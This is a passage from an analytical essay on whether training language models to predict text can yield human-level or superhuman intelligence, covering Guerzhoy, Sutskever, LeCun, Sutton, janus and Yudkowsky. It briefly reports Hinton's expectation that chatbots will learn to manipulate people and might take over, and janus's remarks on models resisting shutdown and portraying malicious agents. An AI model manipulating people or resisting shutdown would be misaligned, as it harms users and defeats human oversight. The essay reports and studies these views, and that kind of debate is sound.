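Michael Guerzhoy, who wrote the teaching material on the octopus, published a rebuttal in the same journal and summarizes it in a 2026 workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. In his view, van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some sources of examples are impossible to learn from in practice, even though a computer can generate the examples quickly. For example, a computer with a secret key can encrypt millions of messages, but if the encryption is good, no feasible amount of training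 on the messages and their encrypted versions will teach a program to encrypt the next message.

The proof therefore shows that hard sources exist, but not that human conversation is one of them. Proving that human conversation is as hard as the worst cases would require an exact enough description of it. Yampolskiy's attempt to define AI-completeness had the same problem.

Guerzhoy also argues from human history. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened here or P equals NP. If P equals NP, the supposedly intractable problems are tractable. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such luck.

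The choice he offers is too narrow. Intractability describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so solving one case of a fixed size, which may have been easy, doesn't tell us whether P equals NP. But this weakens the proof too, because it means the proof doesn't rule out learning human language at the one size that matters. Evolution also had billions of years and a physical world to work with, so its success is no evidence that text is enough.

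### Sorting the sceptics

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper, from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, sorts arguments against language models by what their proponents claim is impossible. It includes arguments by the physicist Roger Penrose, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper called language models "stochastic parrots" and compared them to models like IBM's trigram model.

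| Claim about human-level language | Arguments placed here |
|---|---|
| No computer could produce it | Penrose, from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems |
| Computing it may take impossibly long | Fodor, on working out what is relevant to a situation |
| Language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | van Rooij and colleagues; LeCun on models of the world; Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic |
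| Language models can't represent it at any size | The comparison with trigram models |
| Producing it isn't a matter of computation | Bender and Koller's statement that text "in principle" can't teach meaning |

Guerzhoy reports that surprisingly many of the arguments are really about learnability, including some that seem to claim more. He also finds that even the ones he can state precisely are far from proven.

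Part of the first result follows from his own rules. He treats a critic's claim that language models lack some mechanism, such as a model of the world, as a claim about learning by default, because large enough neural networks can represent almost any mechanism and the only question left is whether training finds it. This reasoning is sound, but a different rule would have given a different count. He also sorted only a handful of well-known arguments and did not survey the field.

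Bender and Koller appear twice in the table because they made two claims. One is about what models can learn from text. GPT-3's arithmetic counts against it, and good advice from a text-only model in a truly unfamiliar emergency would count against it much more. The other is about what the word "meaning" refers to, so no reply from a model could refute it, however useful.

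## Sutskever's detective novel and the case for pretraining, 2023 to 2026

While linguists argued over whether a machine could learn what words mean from text, OpenAI kept training larger models on text. On 15 March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, why he thought this training worked. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) introduces the conversation, and Thompson (2023) published a transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*.

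Sutskever had cited the Hutter Prize in 2011 as a reason to care about text prediction. He told Huang that OpenAI had started with two big ideas, reinforcement learning and learning through compression. A network that compresses data really well, he said, must extract the secrets hidden in it, and so can learn without labels. The sentiment neuron of 2017 had convinced the company that this worked. He said finding the data had been less of a problem than realizing that next-token prediction was worth doing.

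### The last page of the novel

Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" because what people write reflects their hopes, motives and situations. He argued that a network has to represent whatever produced the text to predict it closely, and he expected this representation to sharpen as predictions improved. He thought GPT-4's more accurate next-word prediction was perhaps its most important advance over the earlier ChatGPT.

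Sutskever explained the link between prediction and understanding using the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. The task is to predict the next word after the detective gathers everyone on the last page, announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, and says "that person's name is".

To work out the culprit's name from the clues, a reader has to remember who was where, notice that an alibi fails, understand the motives and see which clues the author planted to mislead. The example therefore illustrates the hardness claim well. It gives less support to Sutskever's further claim that a network understands a text better whenever it predicts the text better. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and six equally likely suspects, naming the culprit with certainty saves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. At GPT-3's rate of roughly 2.5 bits per token, the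 whole novel takes 250,000 bits, so solving the case improves the score by about 0.001 percent.

A model can also beat chance without solving the mystery. If the novel is well known, reviews and plot summaries in the training text name the murderer. If it is new, genre conventions help, since the culprit usually appears early and is rarely the obvious early suspect. The detective's closing speech also often describes the culprit before naming them. A model that used such hints to raise the probability of the right name from 1/6 to 1/2 would reduce its loss on the name from 2.6 bits to 1, and its score alone wouldn't show that it had ignored the clues.

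An unpublished novel that breaks the genre's habits would be a better test. Even then, a perfect predictor might not assign a high probability to any one suspect. If the clues fit two suspects, the best possible prediction divides the probability between them.

Working out the crime improves prediction long before the last page, which supports Sutskever's argument. A model that treats the doctor as a likely culprit from chapter three can predict that he will avoid a question about the night train in chapter seven. Its predictions then improve a little on many sentences and a lot on the culprit's name.

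The example also leaves out time to think. A person trying to name the murderer would put the book down and go over the evidence, but a network predicting the next word has to produce its probabilities at once. Huang took the novel to show that prediction requires reasoning, and asked how GPT-4 had learned to reason. Sutskever's answer was more cautious than his example. He said that reasoning wasn't well defined, that GPT-4 was weaker at it than at some other things, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. Networks did much better when people asked them to think out loud by writing down intermediate steps before answering. He considered unreliability the biggest obstacle to their usefulness.

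### Predicting a person who doesn't exist

Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might bring a model up to human performance but no further. Sutskever disagreed. To predict the next token well, he said, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". For human text, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that once a model has learned how people's characteristics lead to their behavior, a user can ask it about a combination of characteristics that nobody has. It could then guess what someone with far greater mental ability than other people would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

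Whether this works depends on what the model has learned. Suppose a model trains on a million chess games by players rated between 1000 and 2000, with the ratings written at the top of each game. It is then given an empty game with 2600 written at the top. A model that predicts stronger players' moves by looking further ahead may look further still and play better than anyone in its data, but one that has learned the typical moves of each level separately has no basis for predicting play above 2000. Both models could predict the training games almost equally well.

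Training also rewards predicting real text. A genius in a novel says what the novelist imagines a genius would say, so a model that continues the scene faithfully also produces a novelist's idea of genius.

Sutskever's argument differs from the ceiling claim, which is that predicting what people have already written can take more than human ability. He relied instead on the model extrapolating beyond what people write. A few weeks later, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the ceiling claim into a warning.

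The blog New Savanna quoted Sutskever's answer as an example of how machine learning ignores what others already know about its subject, and compared the field to a whaling voyage whose captain knows all about ships and little about whales. The complaint is partly fair here, since psychologists have studied how human abilities vary, and Sutskever gave no evidence that the variation follows a pattern that continues beyond the most able people.

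### Compressing the task together with the text

In August 2023, Sutskever gave a more mathematical version of his case at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes the talk, and *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* contains a transcript.

Sutskever began with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Theorems guarantee that a network with low error on its training examples will also do well on new examples of the same kind, provided that the training examples outnumber the network's parameters. Learning from unlabeled text has no such guarantee. The network learns to predict text, but its builders want it to do something else, such as sort reviews into good and bad. He found it mysterious that learning to predict text should help with such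 tasks.

His explanation uses two files. X is a large body of unlabeled text, and Y holds the data of the task. For a sufficiently good compressor C,

|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

where XY is the two files joined together and the bars mean length in bits. Suppose X shrinks to 1,000,000 bits and Y, a set of film reviews marked good or bad, shrinks to 5,000. Joined together, they might shrink to 1,003,000. The 2,000 bits saved come from patterns that the two files share, such as the words people use when they are disappointed. A better compressor finds more shared patterns, so it gets more help with the task from the unlabeled text. The GPT-2 researchers' argument covered only tasks that occur in the training text, whereas this one covers any task that has some structure in common with it.

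The best conceivable compressor stores a file as the shortest program that prints it. The length of that program is the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K(X). For any other compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + |C| + a constant

where |C| is the length of the program that restores files compressed with C. The reason is that one way to print the file is to run that program on C's output, so the shortest program can't be much longer than the two together. Applied to X and Y joined together, this ideal compressor gets all the help from X that anyone could get.

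No computer can run the ideal method, but Sutskever proposed that training a large network is a rough approximation of it, since a network with many layers is a small computer and training searches among the programs it can run. Larger networks would come closer to the ideal.

He conceded that people can explain GPT models without this theory, as systems that learn which texts tend to follow which. So he offered evidence from images. In 2020 OpenAI had trained a transformer called iGPT to predict pictures one pixel at a time. As its pixel prediction improved, a simple classifier that used the network's internal values got better at recognizing what the pictures showed. After further training on labeled pictures, the whole network classified 99 percent of a standard set of small images correctly. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, iGPT fell slightly short of the best methods for learning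 without labels.

These results fit the theory, but the comparison between trained networks and the ideal compressor remains loose. An ideal compressor searches all programs, while training changes a network in small steps from its current state. For example, an ideal compressor would find the secret key to Guerzhoy's encrypted messages, but no feasible training would. According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, someone at the talk raised a related objection, that the order of the data affects what a network learns but not Kolmogorov complexity. Sutskever admitted that his account still needed a lot of hand-waving.

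### Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's teacher in Toronto and a co-author of the 2011 paper, made the claim on television that October. In CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), he agreed with people who say that chatbots only predict the next word, but said, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a simple goal needs only simple means. It doesn't show that GPT-4 is intelligent, because its predictions might not be accurate enough to require intelligence. Hinton therefore tested GPT-4 himself. He told it that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to repaint the blue rooms and let the yellow ones fade. It also warned that painting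 the yellow rooms would waste resources and might leave the color slightly off, which he hadn't thought of.

Since Hinton had invented the riddle, GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the answer. But a single success is little evidence of how often the model fails. The critic Gary Marcus made this objection in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, arguing that systems that can't reliably solve basic problems shouldn't be credited with "understanding" in any deep sense. He called much of their output unreliable mimicry. Sutskever had accepted that the models were unreliable, but he and Marcus disagreed about whether unreliable understanding is still understanding. People use the word both ways, though a student who gets four out of five sums right has understood something about addition.

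In an interview for WNYC Studios' *"It's Far Too Late" to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton also defended the comparison between prediction and human writing. The interviewer felt that he chose his own words deliberately, from the top down. Hinton replied that a word comes to a writer halfway through a sentence because it fits, and the writer can explain why only by making up a partly true story afterwards.

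Hinton expected chatbots to learn to manipulate people because they had read every novel and all of Machiavelli, and he thought machines might take over. He said people should think hard about what happens next because "these things do understand."

### Whether text is too thin

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and for many years led AI research at Meta, has argued that text contains too little information about the world to produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model at the time. The estimate assumes about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly 20 megabytes per second. LeCun also points out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. He thinks they can do this because they have already learned, by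 watching and acting, how objects move.

The byte count exaggerates the difference. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the 10¹⁵ bytes are repetition that a good compressor would remove. Children who are blind from birth receive far less data and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else, although they learn about objects by touch, which a language model can't do.

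Sutskever had answered the general objection in his conversation with Huang. He said that a person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime and so needs other sources of information, but a network can train on trillions. Text-only networks can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, he said, although they have never seen a color. He argued that visual information leaks into text slowly, but that a large amount of text makes up for this. He compared the relation between text and vision to an exchange rate and rejected the idea that some things are impossible to learn from text, though he accepted that a model would learn additional things from images.

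The example of colors supports Sutskever, but people write about colors constantly. Most people know how far a glass can tip before it spills, but few ever describe it. If text is a poor enough substitute for experience, a model would need more text about this than anyone has written.

Sutskever took up the driving example two years later, in Patel's second interview with him. He said that evolution has prepared people to see and move, and that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive. But he added that people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning than models do. This diagnosis differs from LeCun's, since a model that learns poorly would remain behind people even if it trained on video.

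### What people would say and what will happen

In September 2025, Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Sutton's best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), argues that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of larger language models often cite it, but Sutton disputes their view of what such models learn.

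Patel said that to predict trillions of tokens, a language model would have to build a model of the world. Sutton replied that people have a model of the world and language models mimic people. He said language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that nothing in them changes when events differ from their predictions. Patel answered that next-token prediction is a matter of predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton responded that the next token is what the model should output, but what matters is how the world reacts to it.

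Sutton also argued that language models have no goal. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and said that predicting tokens doesn't influence those tokens. Without a goal, he said, no answer counts as right or wrong, so what a model learns from text can't serve as a starting point for later learning. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and evidently had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is calculation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

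Some of Sutton's argument goes too far, because much text records what happened. Predicting the next entry in a ship's log means predicting the weather as well as the officer. His argument is more persuasive about consequences. Diaries that mention umbrellas often mention rain, so a good predictor expects rain after reading about an umbrella, but carrying an umbrella doesn't bring rain. A learner that could act and see what follows would soon discover this, while one that only reads has to learn it from what people happen to write about causes and experiments. Such writing helps, but the model can't choose an experiment that nobody has reported.

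*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, accepts that an architecture built on continual learning might be a better approach. It objects that Sutton doesn't use words in their ordinary sense, for example by counting only aims that change the outside world as "goals".

Patel gave his own reply on 4 October in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, each "a token long". The model guesses a token, and the text shows whether the guess was right. The comparison leaves out the consequences that Sutton cares about, because the rest of the text stays the same whatever the model guesses. But Patel mainly argued that imitation can help models learn from real outcomes later. He compared text to fossil fuels, which are limited but were not a dead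 end for civilization. He expected language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

Sutton later co-founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he was milder about language models. He called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite internet. According to the page's summary, he thinks they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint was that their weights never change while people use them.

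### The end of pretraining "as we know it"

By then Sutskever, too, was concerned that the internet is finite. In 2023 he had told Patel that training data would run out one day but that the situation was "still quite good". He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. That December, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He argued that computing power keeps growing but the data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". He also compared the data to fossil fuels and said that the field had reached "peak data".

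In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, adding parameters without adding text reduces only one of two error terms, so the loss levels off above that of an ideal model no matter how much computing power a laboratory uses. If the last improvements in prediction require the most intelligence, as Gwern Branwen argued, a shortage of text would stop progress just before those improvements.

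The Decoder pointed out that people can copy data but not oil, and suggested that Sutskever meant the knowledge in the data, which copying doesn't increase. According to *Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, he believed that existing data could still take AI further. The ways forward he mentioned were agents, synthetic data and o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering (Clark, 2024).

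Synthetic data is training material produced by a program, often another model. Sutton and Javed consider using it a mistake. They argue that the world is far more complex than any program that imitates it, and that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would first have to work out what the right data looks like. Their objection is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

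### The move to reinforcement learning

In his second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, because they knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model. He now doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He had an interest in this view, since his company had raised $3 billion for research that departs from the usual approach. He wouldn't describe his ideas in detail, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that little else is known about the company.

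Companies had meanwhile begun to scale up reinforcement learning. As Sutskever described it, a model works on a problem for thousands of steps, a grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. The model therefore learns nothing from an attempt until it has finished, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. He said, citing posts on Twitter, that companies now used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The claim is hearsay, but it fits an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which judged in September 2025 that OpenAI had likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 thus departed from the pattern of GPT-3, which had improved on GPT-2 mostly by training a larger predictor on more text.

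Sutskever saw a drawback in reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses all available text, but reinforcement learning requires researchers to choose the tasks, and he suspected that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want their models to do well. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models resembled the first. This could explain why a model that scores highly on difficult tests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

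Sutskever called it fundamental that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. Hinton had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. He noted that a chatbot with about a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion, and inferred that it might have a better way of learning. Hinton was comparing how much knowledge models and people store per connection, while Sutskever was comparing how much ability they get from each example.

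### What is left of the learnability claim

The strict version of the learnability claim is that training a model only to predict text will in practice produce general intelligence. Sutskever's position in 2023 was close to this. He told Huang that training after pretraining teaches a model "not new knowledge" but which behavior people want from it. That position is harder to maintain for later models, because their developers also train them on graded problems. The Olympiad results of 2025 came after such training, so they can't be credited to text prediction alone.

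A weaker version is that the rest wouldn't work without prediction. The arithmetic of reinforcement learning supports this. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1/p attempts on average to earn its first reward. Suppose a problem has a single correct solution of 50 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. An untrained network would need about 10²³⁵ attempts to find it by guessing. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would need about a hundred. Patel made the same point to Sutton, saying that imitation lets models get answers right some of the time, so that training on experience has something to build on.

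Sutton answered that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to become locked into it, and that methods that learn from experience have always eventually overtaken theirs. This is a forecast based on past cases, and he acknowledged that the two approaches could in principle work together.

An experiment could help show how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from pretraining. Researchers would take the model as it was before reinforcement learning and have it attempt each problem thousands of times. If it occasionally solves a problem, reinforcement learning has mostly made an existing ability more reliable, and much of that ability comes from learning to predict text. If it never does, the later training probably added something new. Outsiders can run this test on models whose developers publish both versions, but OpenAI hasn't released the purely pretrained versions of GPT-4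 or GPT-5.

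## The claim as a warning, from "Simulators" to "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators"

Sutskever saw what text prediction could achieve as a reason to train larger models. Writers on AI risk accepted much of his reasoning but drew a warning from it. They argued against the comforting belief that a model trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the people who wrote it. The ceiling claim contradicts this belief, because it holds that predicting text can take more ability than its writers had. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* attributes the belief to a guest at a housewarming party, and another forum user had heard it from skilled engineers at Google.

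### The structure behind the text

*Simulators*, a widely read essay published in September 2022, before ChatGPT, made a version of the claim. The pseudonymous researcher janus wrote it while working at Conjecture. Janus argued that if a language model's loss kept falling, the model would have to predict every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals, and would pass the Turing test.

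This is the hardness claim again. Janus knew of no explicit discussion of this limit before GPT, apart from a consensus among Wikipedia editors that understanding language is AI-complete. But Mahoney had argued the case in 1999, and Sutskever, Martens and Hinton had cited it in 2011, so evidently not everyone who wrote about AI risk knew of the compression researchers' argument. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, an earlier forum post, had also described scaling up a transformer "to some ridiculous size" as a possible route to general intelligence, though not the most likely one.

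Janus then argued that the most capable example in a dataset doesn't limit what a model can learn from it, although researchers who train a program to copy a skilled person usually assume that the copy can't surpass the original. For Janus, the limit is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning everything that the examples together reveal about what follows from what.

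For example, suppose one hiker's diary describes taking a short path from the village to the bridge and then getting lost. Another hiker's diary describes wandering for hours before reaching the bridge and then taking a short path to the mill. Neither hiker knew the quick way from the village to the mill, but a model that predicts both diaries well has learned both halves of it.

Janus's own example was the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to predict recorded sequences of actions labeled with their outcomes, so a user can ask it for a sequence with a good outcome. According to janus, it matched the best systems that learn from recordings, even though the recorded actions were random. But ordinary text seldom comes with a label for how good the thinking in it is, and janus conceded that extracting the knowledge might not be trivial. If a user simply asks the model to continue a hiker's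 diary, it should predict more wandering.

Janus also gave two reasons why a real model might never reach the limit. Some of the necessary predictions may be too difficult for current methods at any scale. Or the text may not contain enough information to improve them, so that a model reaches the entropy of the text before general intelligence.

### A predictor without a goal

Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly imagined a single system that pursues a goal. Janus thought a language model was different and compared it to the laws of physics. Those laws govern people and rocks but don't have people's goals. Similarly, a model can continue a story about a hero and a villain without having either character's goals. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

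Janus argued that training a model to predict text gives it no reason to make the world's text more predictable or to resist being switched off. A system whose own goal was to predict text well might do either, but a model's predictions during pretraining have no effect on the text that comes next, because that text is already written.

This is partly reassuring, but janus also argued that a model trained on prediction can portray agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to its own. A more powerful predictor can therefore portray a more capable malicious agent. The reassurance also assumes that the trained model has acquired only the aim it was trained for, a question janus left open.

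### Convergence to general intelligence

In December 2022, *The Limit of Language Models* restated janus's sentence about the universe as the thesis that a model converges towards general intelligence as its loss on humanity's text approaches the lowest possible value. A footnote specifies that this means strongly superhuman intelligence.

The argument for it is that language is a model of the world and GPT-3 is a model of language, so GPT-3 is a model of the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A copy of a map is also a map of the territory, but it repeats the first map's mistakes. Michael had already pointed out one way that text misrepresents the world, which is that people write disproportionately about what is unusual.

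The stronger part of the post is its list of text that people record but do not invent, such as timestamps, log files, databases and experimental results. Predicting such text means predicting the world. On this basis, the post holds that a perfect predictor would know at least everything people have written down about the world, and would also draw conclusions that follow from the written record but that nobody has yet drawn.

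The post argues that more training on Go only makes a program better at Go, whereas training on text rewards every kind of knowledge that text contains. It concludes that text prediction is "not an inherently safe optimisation target". A footnote limits the warning to particular circumstances and denies that such models are dangerous by nature.

The post's caveats weaken its thesis more than its conclusion suggests. Much practical knowledge has never been written down, and any real model is limited by its data and its architecture. The recorded text may also be consistent with many possible worlds besides ours. If two theories of physics agree on every experiment that people have described, even a perfect predictor can't determine which is true. The post still concludes that arbitrarily accurate prediction would probably require superhuman intelligence, because people have already recorded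 so much.

### The koan

Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about AI risk for two decades when he took up the question in April 2023. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asked, in what he called a koan, whether the difficulty of this task stops at human intelligence, or at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

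His first example was a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Someone can write the line "8,051, 83, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. The predictor gets 8,051 first and has to find its factors. With primes of 300 digits each, a computer can still write the line instantly, but no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time.

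The scoring rule measures the gap in bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power can factor the product, so it needs at most 1 bit for the first prime, to settle which of the two comes first, and none for the second. A predictor that can't factor the product needs about 1,000 bits for the first prime. The text contains all the information needed to find the primes, so the gap is due only to computation. Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may have to be more intelligent than whatever produced the text.

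His other examples extend the point to ordinary writing:

- The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports what happened that day. Perhaps no human could have predicted either.
- A person makes mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistakes a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.
- People spend hours or days on some texts. GPT-4 has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky put loosely at 200.
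- Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words. Giving the next one a probability of 20 percent, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has ever posted, would take a mind far beyond GPT-4.

The last example is the weakest, because the choice of a nonsense word may be pure chance, which no predictor can reduce. None of the examples shows how much of what people fail to predict is due to chance.

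Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that a model predicts people by becoming like them. He compared the task to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which you don't do by behaving like a handaxe and then easily working out which handaxe to be. He thought most of the work of predicting someone's next word was inferring who they are and what they are thinking. A model playing a person who makes mistakes is like an actress who knows which mistakes to make but need not be as error-prone as her character.

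He wrote that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Since the task is both different and harder, he concluded, it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

### Harder than AI-complete

If the first conclusion is right, "AI-complete" understates the difficulty of language modeling. Yampolskiy's definition of the term covers only problems that people can solve, and everyone alive working together couldn't factor a 600-digit number in a reasonable time.

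The prime number example accounts only for the extra difficulty. Predicting a text made up entirely of such lists would require only a narrow program, as would a collection of ships' logs, so the breadth has to come from the rest of human writing.

The conclusion also concerns a perfect predictor, or at least one that keeps improving. Later retellings, such as AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, use the argument to refute the belief that language models can't surpass the smartest human writers. The argument does show that the data don't impose this limit, but it doesn't rule out limits of training.

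### Lottery numbers and encrypted moves

Yudkowsky's critics concentrated on that gap. The researcher Jan Kulveit wrote the most detailed reply, in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that predicting the next token has no ceiling at human level. But he called the comparison with being human clearly wrong, because part of what a human brain does is predict what its senses will report next, and that task has no upper limit either. His example was a friend who had analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the work that detected the Higgs boson, which required a brain that could predict the results of particle collisions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post that Kulveit cites, also describes the brain as a system that minimizes its prediction errors.

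Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to do GPT's task. Kulveit replied that such a comparison makes sense only at a stated level of performance, and that while a person can't predict internet text as well as GPT-4, GPT-4 can't do with its input what a person does with theirs. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person could remember, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent.

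The dispute resurfaced when LessWrong users reviewed the most important posts of 2023. One defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that almost every task, including chess and calculating the digits of π, allows performance beyond human level, and that many people get this wrong. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. That reading is correct, but it makes the first conclusion less remarkable.

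Kulveit's more damaging point was that you can learn little about what a system will achieve from its objective. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and you can't learn much about human abilities from that. A model has limited computing power and has to use it where it helps most. Trying to predict someone's random slips of the tongue would waste it. The simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the process that caused them, and a model that did this would think somewhat like the person. This directly opposes Yudkowsky's second conclusion.

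The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the same point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who guesses wins a third of the time, which is unimpressive. Christiano thinks reaching GPT-4's actual score on its task is probably much easier than doing what a person does at a person's level.

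Like the encrypted moves, the list of primes provides almost no training signal, because a model that gets better at factoring six-digit numbers gains almost nothing on 600-digit ones. Experimental results and news stories are more promising, because a slightly better understanding of chemistry or politics slightly improves the predictions.

### Thinking about people or thinking like them

Christiano accepted more of Yudkowsky's second conclusion than Kulveit did. He expected a GPT to think very differently from humans and, in the limit, to become much smarter than them. But he distinguished two ways prediction could make a model useful. The model might reason well in order to predict what people write, or it might reason well by predicting what people write when they reason.

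Christiano proposed comparing two prompts. In one, the model predicts how a news story will turn out. In the other, it predicts the words of a person who thinks through the story step by step. If the second works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead it to correct conclusions as they do people. Christiano thought each prompt would be better in some respects, and that the second would be more useful for most economically valuable work. Near the limit, a model would have almost no use for the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before then, so how much each route contributes would remain a question for experiments.

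Another participant objected that a future GPT trained only on chess games between humans would mainly learn to model how Magnus Carlsen thinks in a given position. Stockfish, a chess program built to win, would easily beat it. Someone replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner first, a user can write "White wins" at the top of an empty game and let the model fill in White's moves.

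This works only up to a point, because Black makes mistakes in the games that White wins, so the heading may lead the model to expect a weak Black as much as a strong White. The objector answered that Stockfish remained far stronger for the same amount of computation. The exchange does not refute the ceiling claim, but it casts doubt on whether prediction is an efficient way to exceed that ceiling.

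A further objection, which a commenter credited to Yann LeCun, is that a model could predict the next token of human text superhumanly well and still be unable to write long texts, because when it continues its own output it has to build on its own mistakes. If each token has a 1 percent chance of an error from which the model can't recover, a 500-token answer avoids such errors only about 0.7 percent of the time. The commenter had watched ChatGPT claim in a chess analysis that a queen was captured when it wasn't, and then go on as if it had been. The calculation applies only to errors the model can't recover from. People also make mistakes in drafts and then fix them, and researchers can measure how often models do the same.

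### From the training task to the trained model

Yudkowsky ended his essay by saying that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". A reviewer called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone asserts a bold claim but defends a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that GPTs train on a prediction task. The bold claim is that a trained GPT is a predictor and neither an imitator nor a simulator, and the essay's examples are barely relevant to the bold claim.

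The training task determines which networks training will favor, but several very different networks might score equally well on it.

Janus's word "simulator" had the same weakness. In another review, a critic of "Simulators" took the essay to mean that GPT works by stepping a model of the writer forward in time. But a text might give a hash (a short scrambled code computed from a message) and then the message. The writer had the message first, so simulating the writer wouldn't help recover it from the hash. To predict the message, GPT-4 has to work it out from the hash.

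A defender replied that the critic had misread janus. The simulation is the process of repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text, and the claim doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. Janus replied to Yudkowsky that a predictor becomes a simulator once someone feeds its output back into it. On this reading, Yudkowsky's essay describes what the network must be good at to score well, while janus's describes what people get when they let it run. The critic then reasonably asked what calling a model a "simulator" helps us predict, if the word describes almost any system that runs step by step.

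### A job or a species

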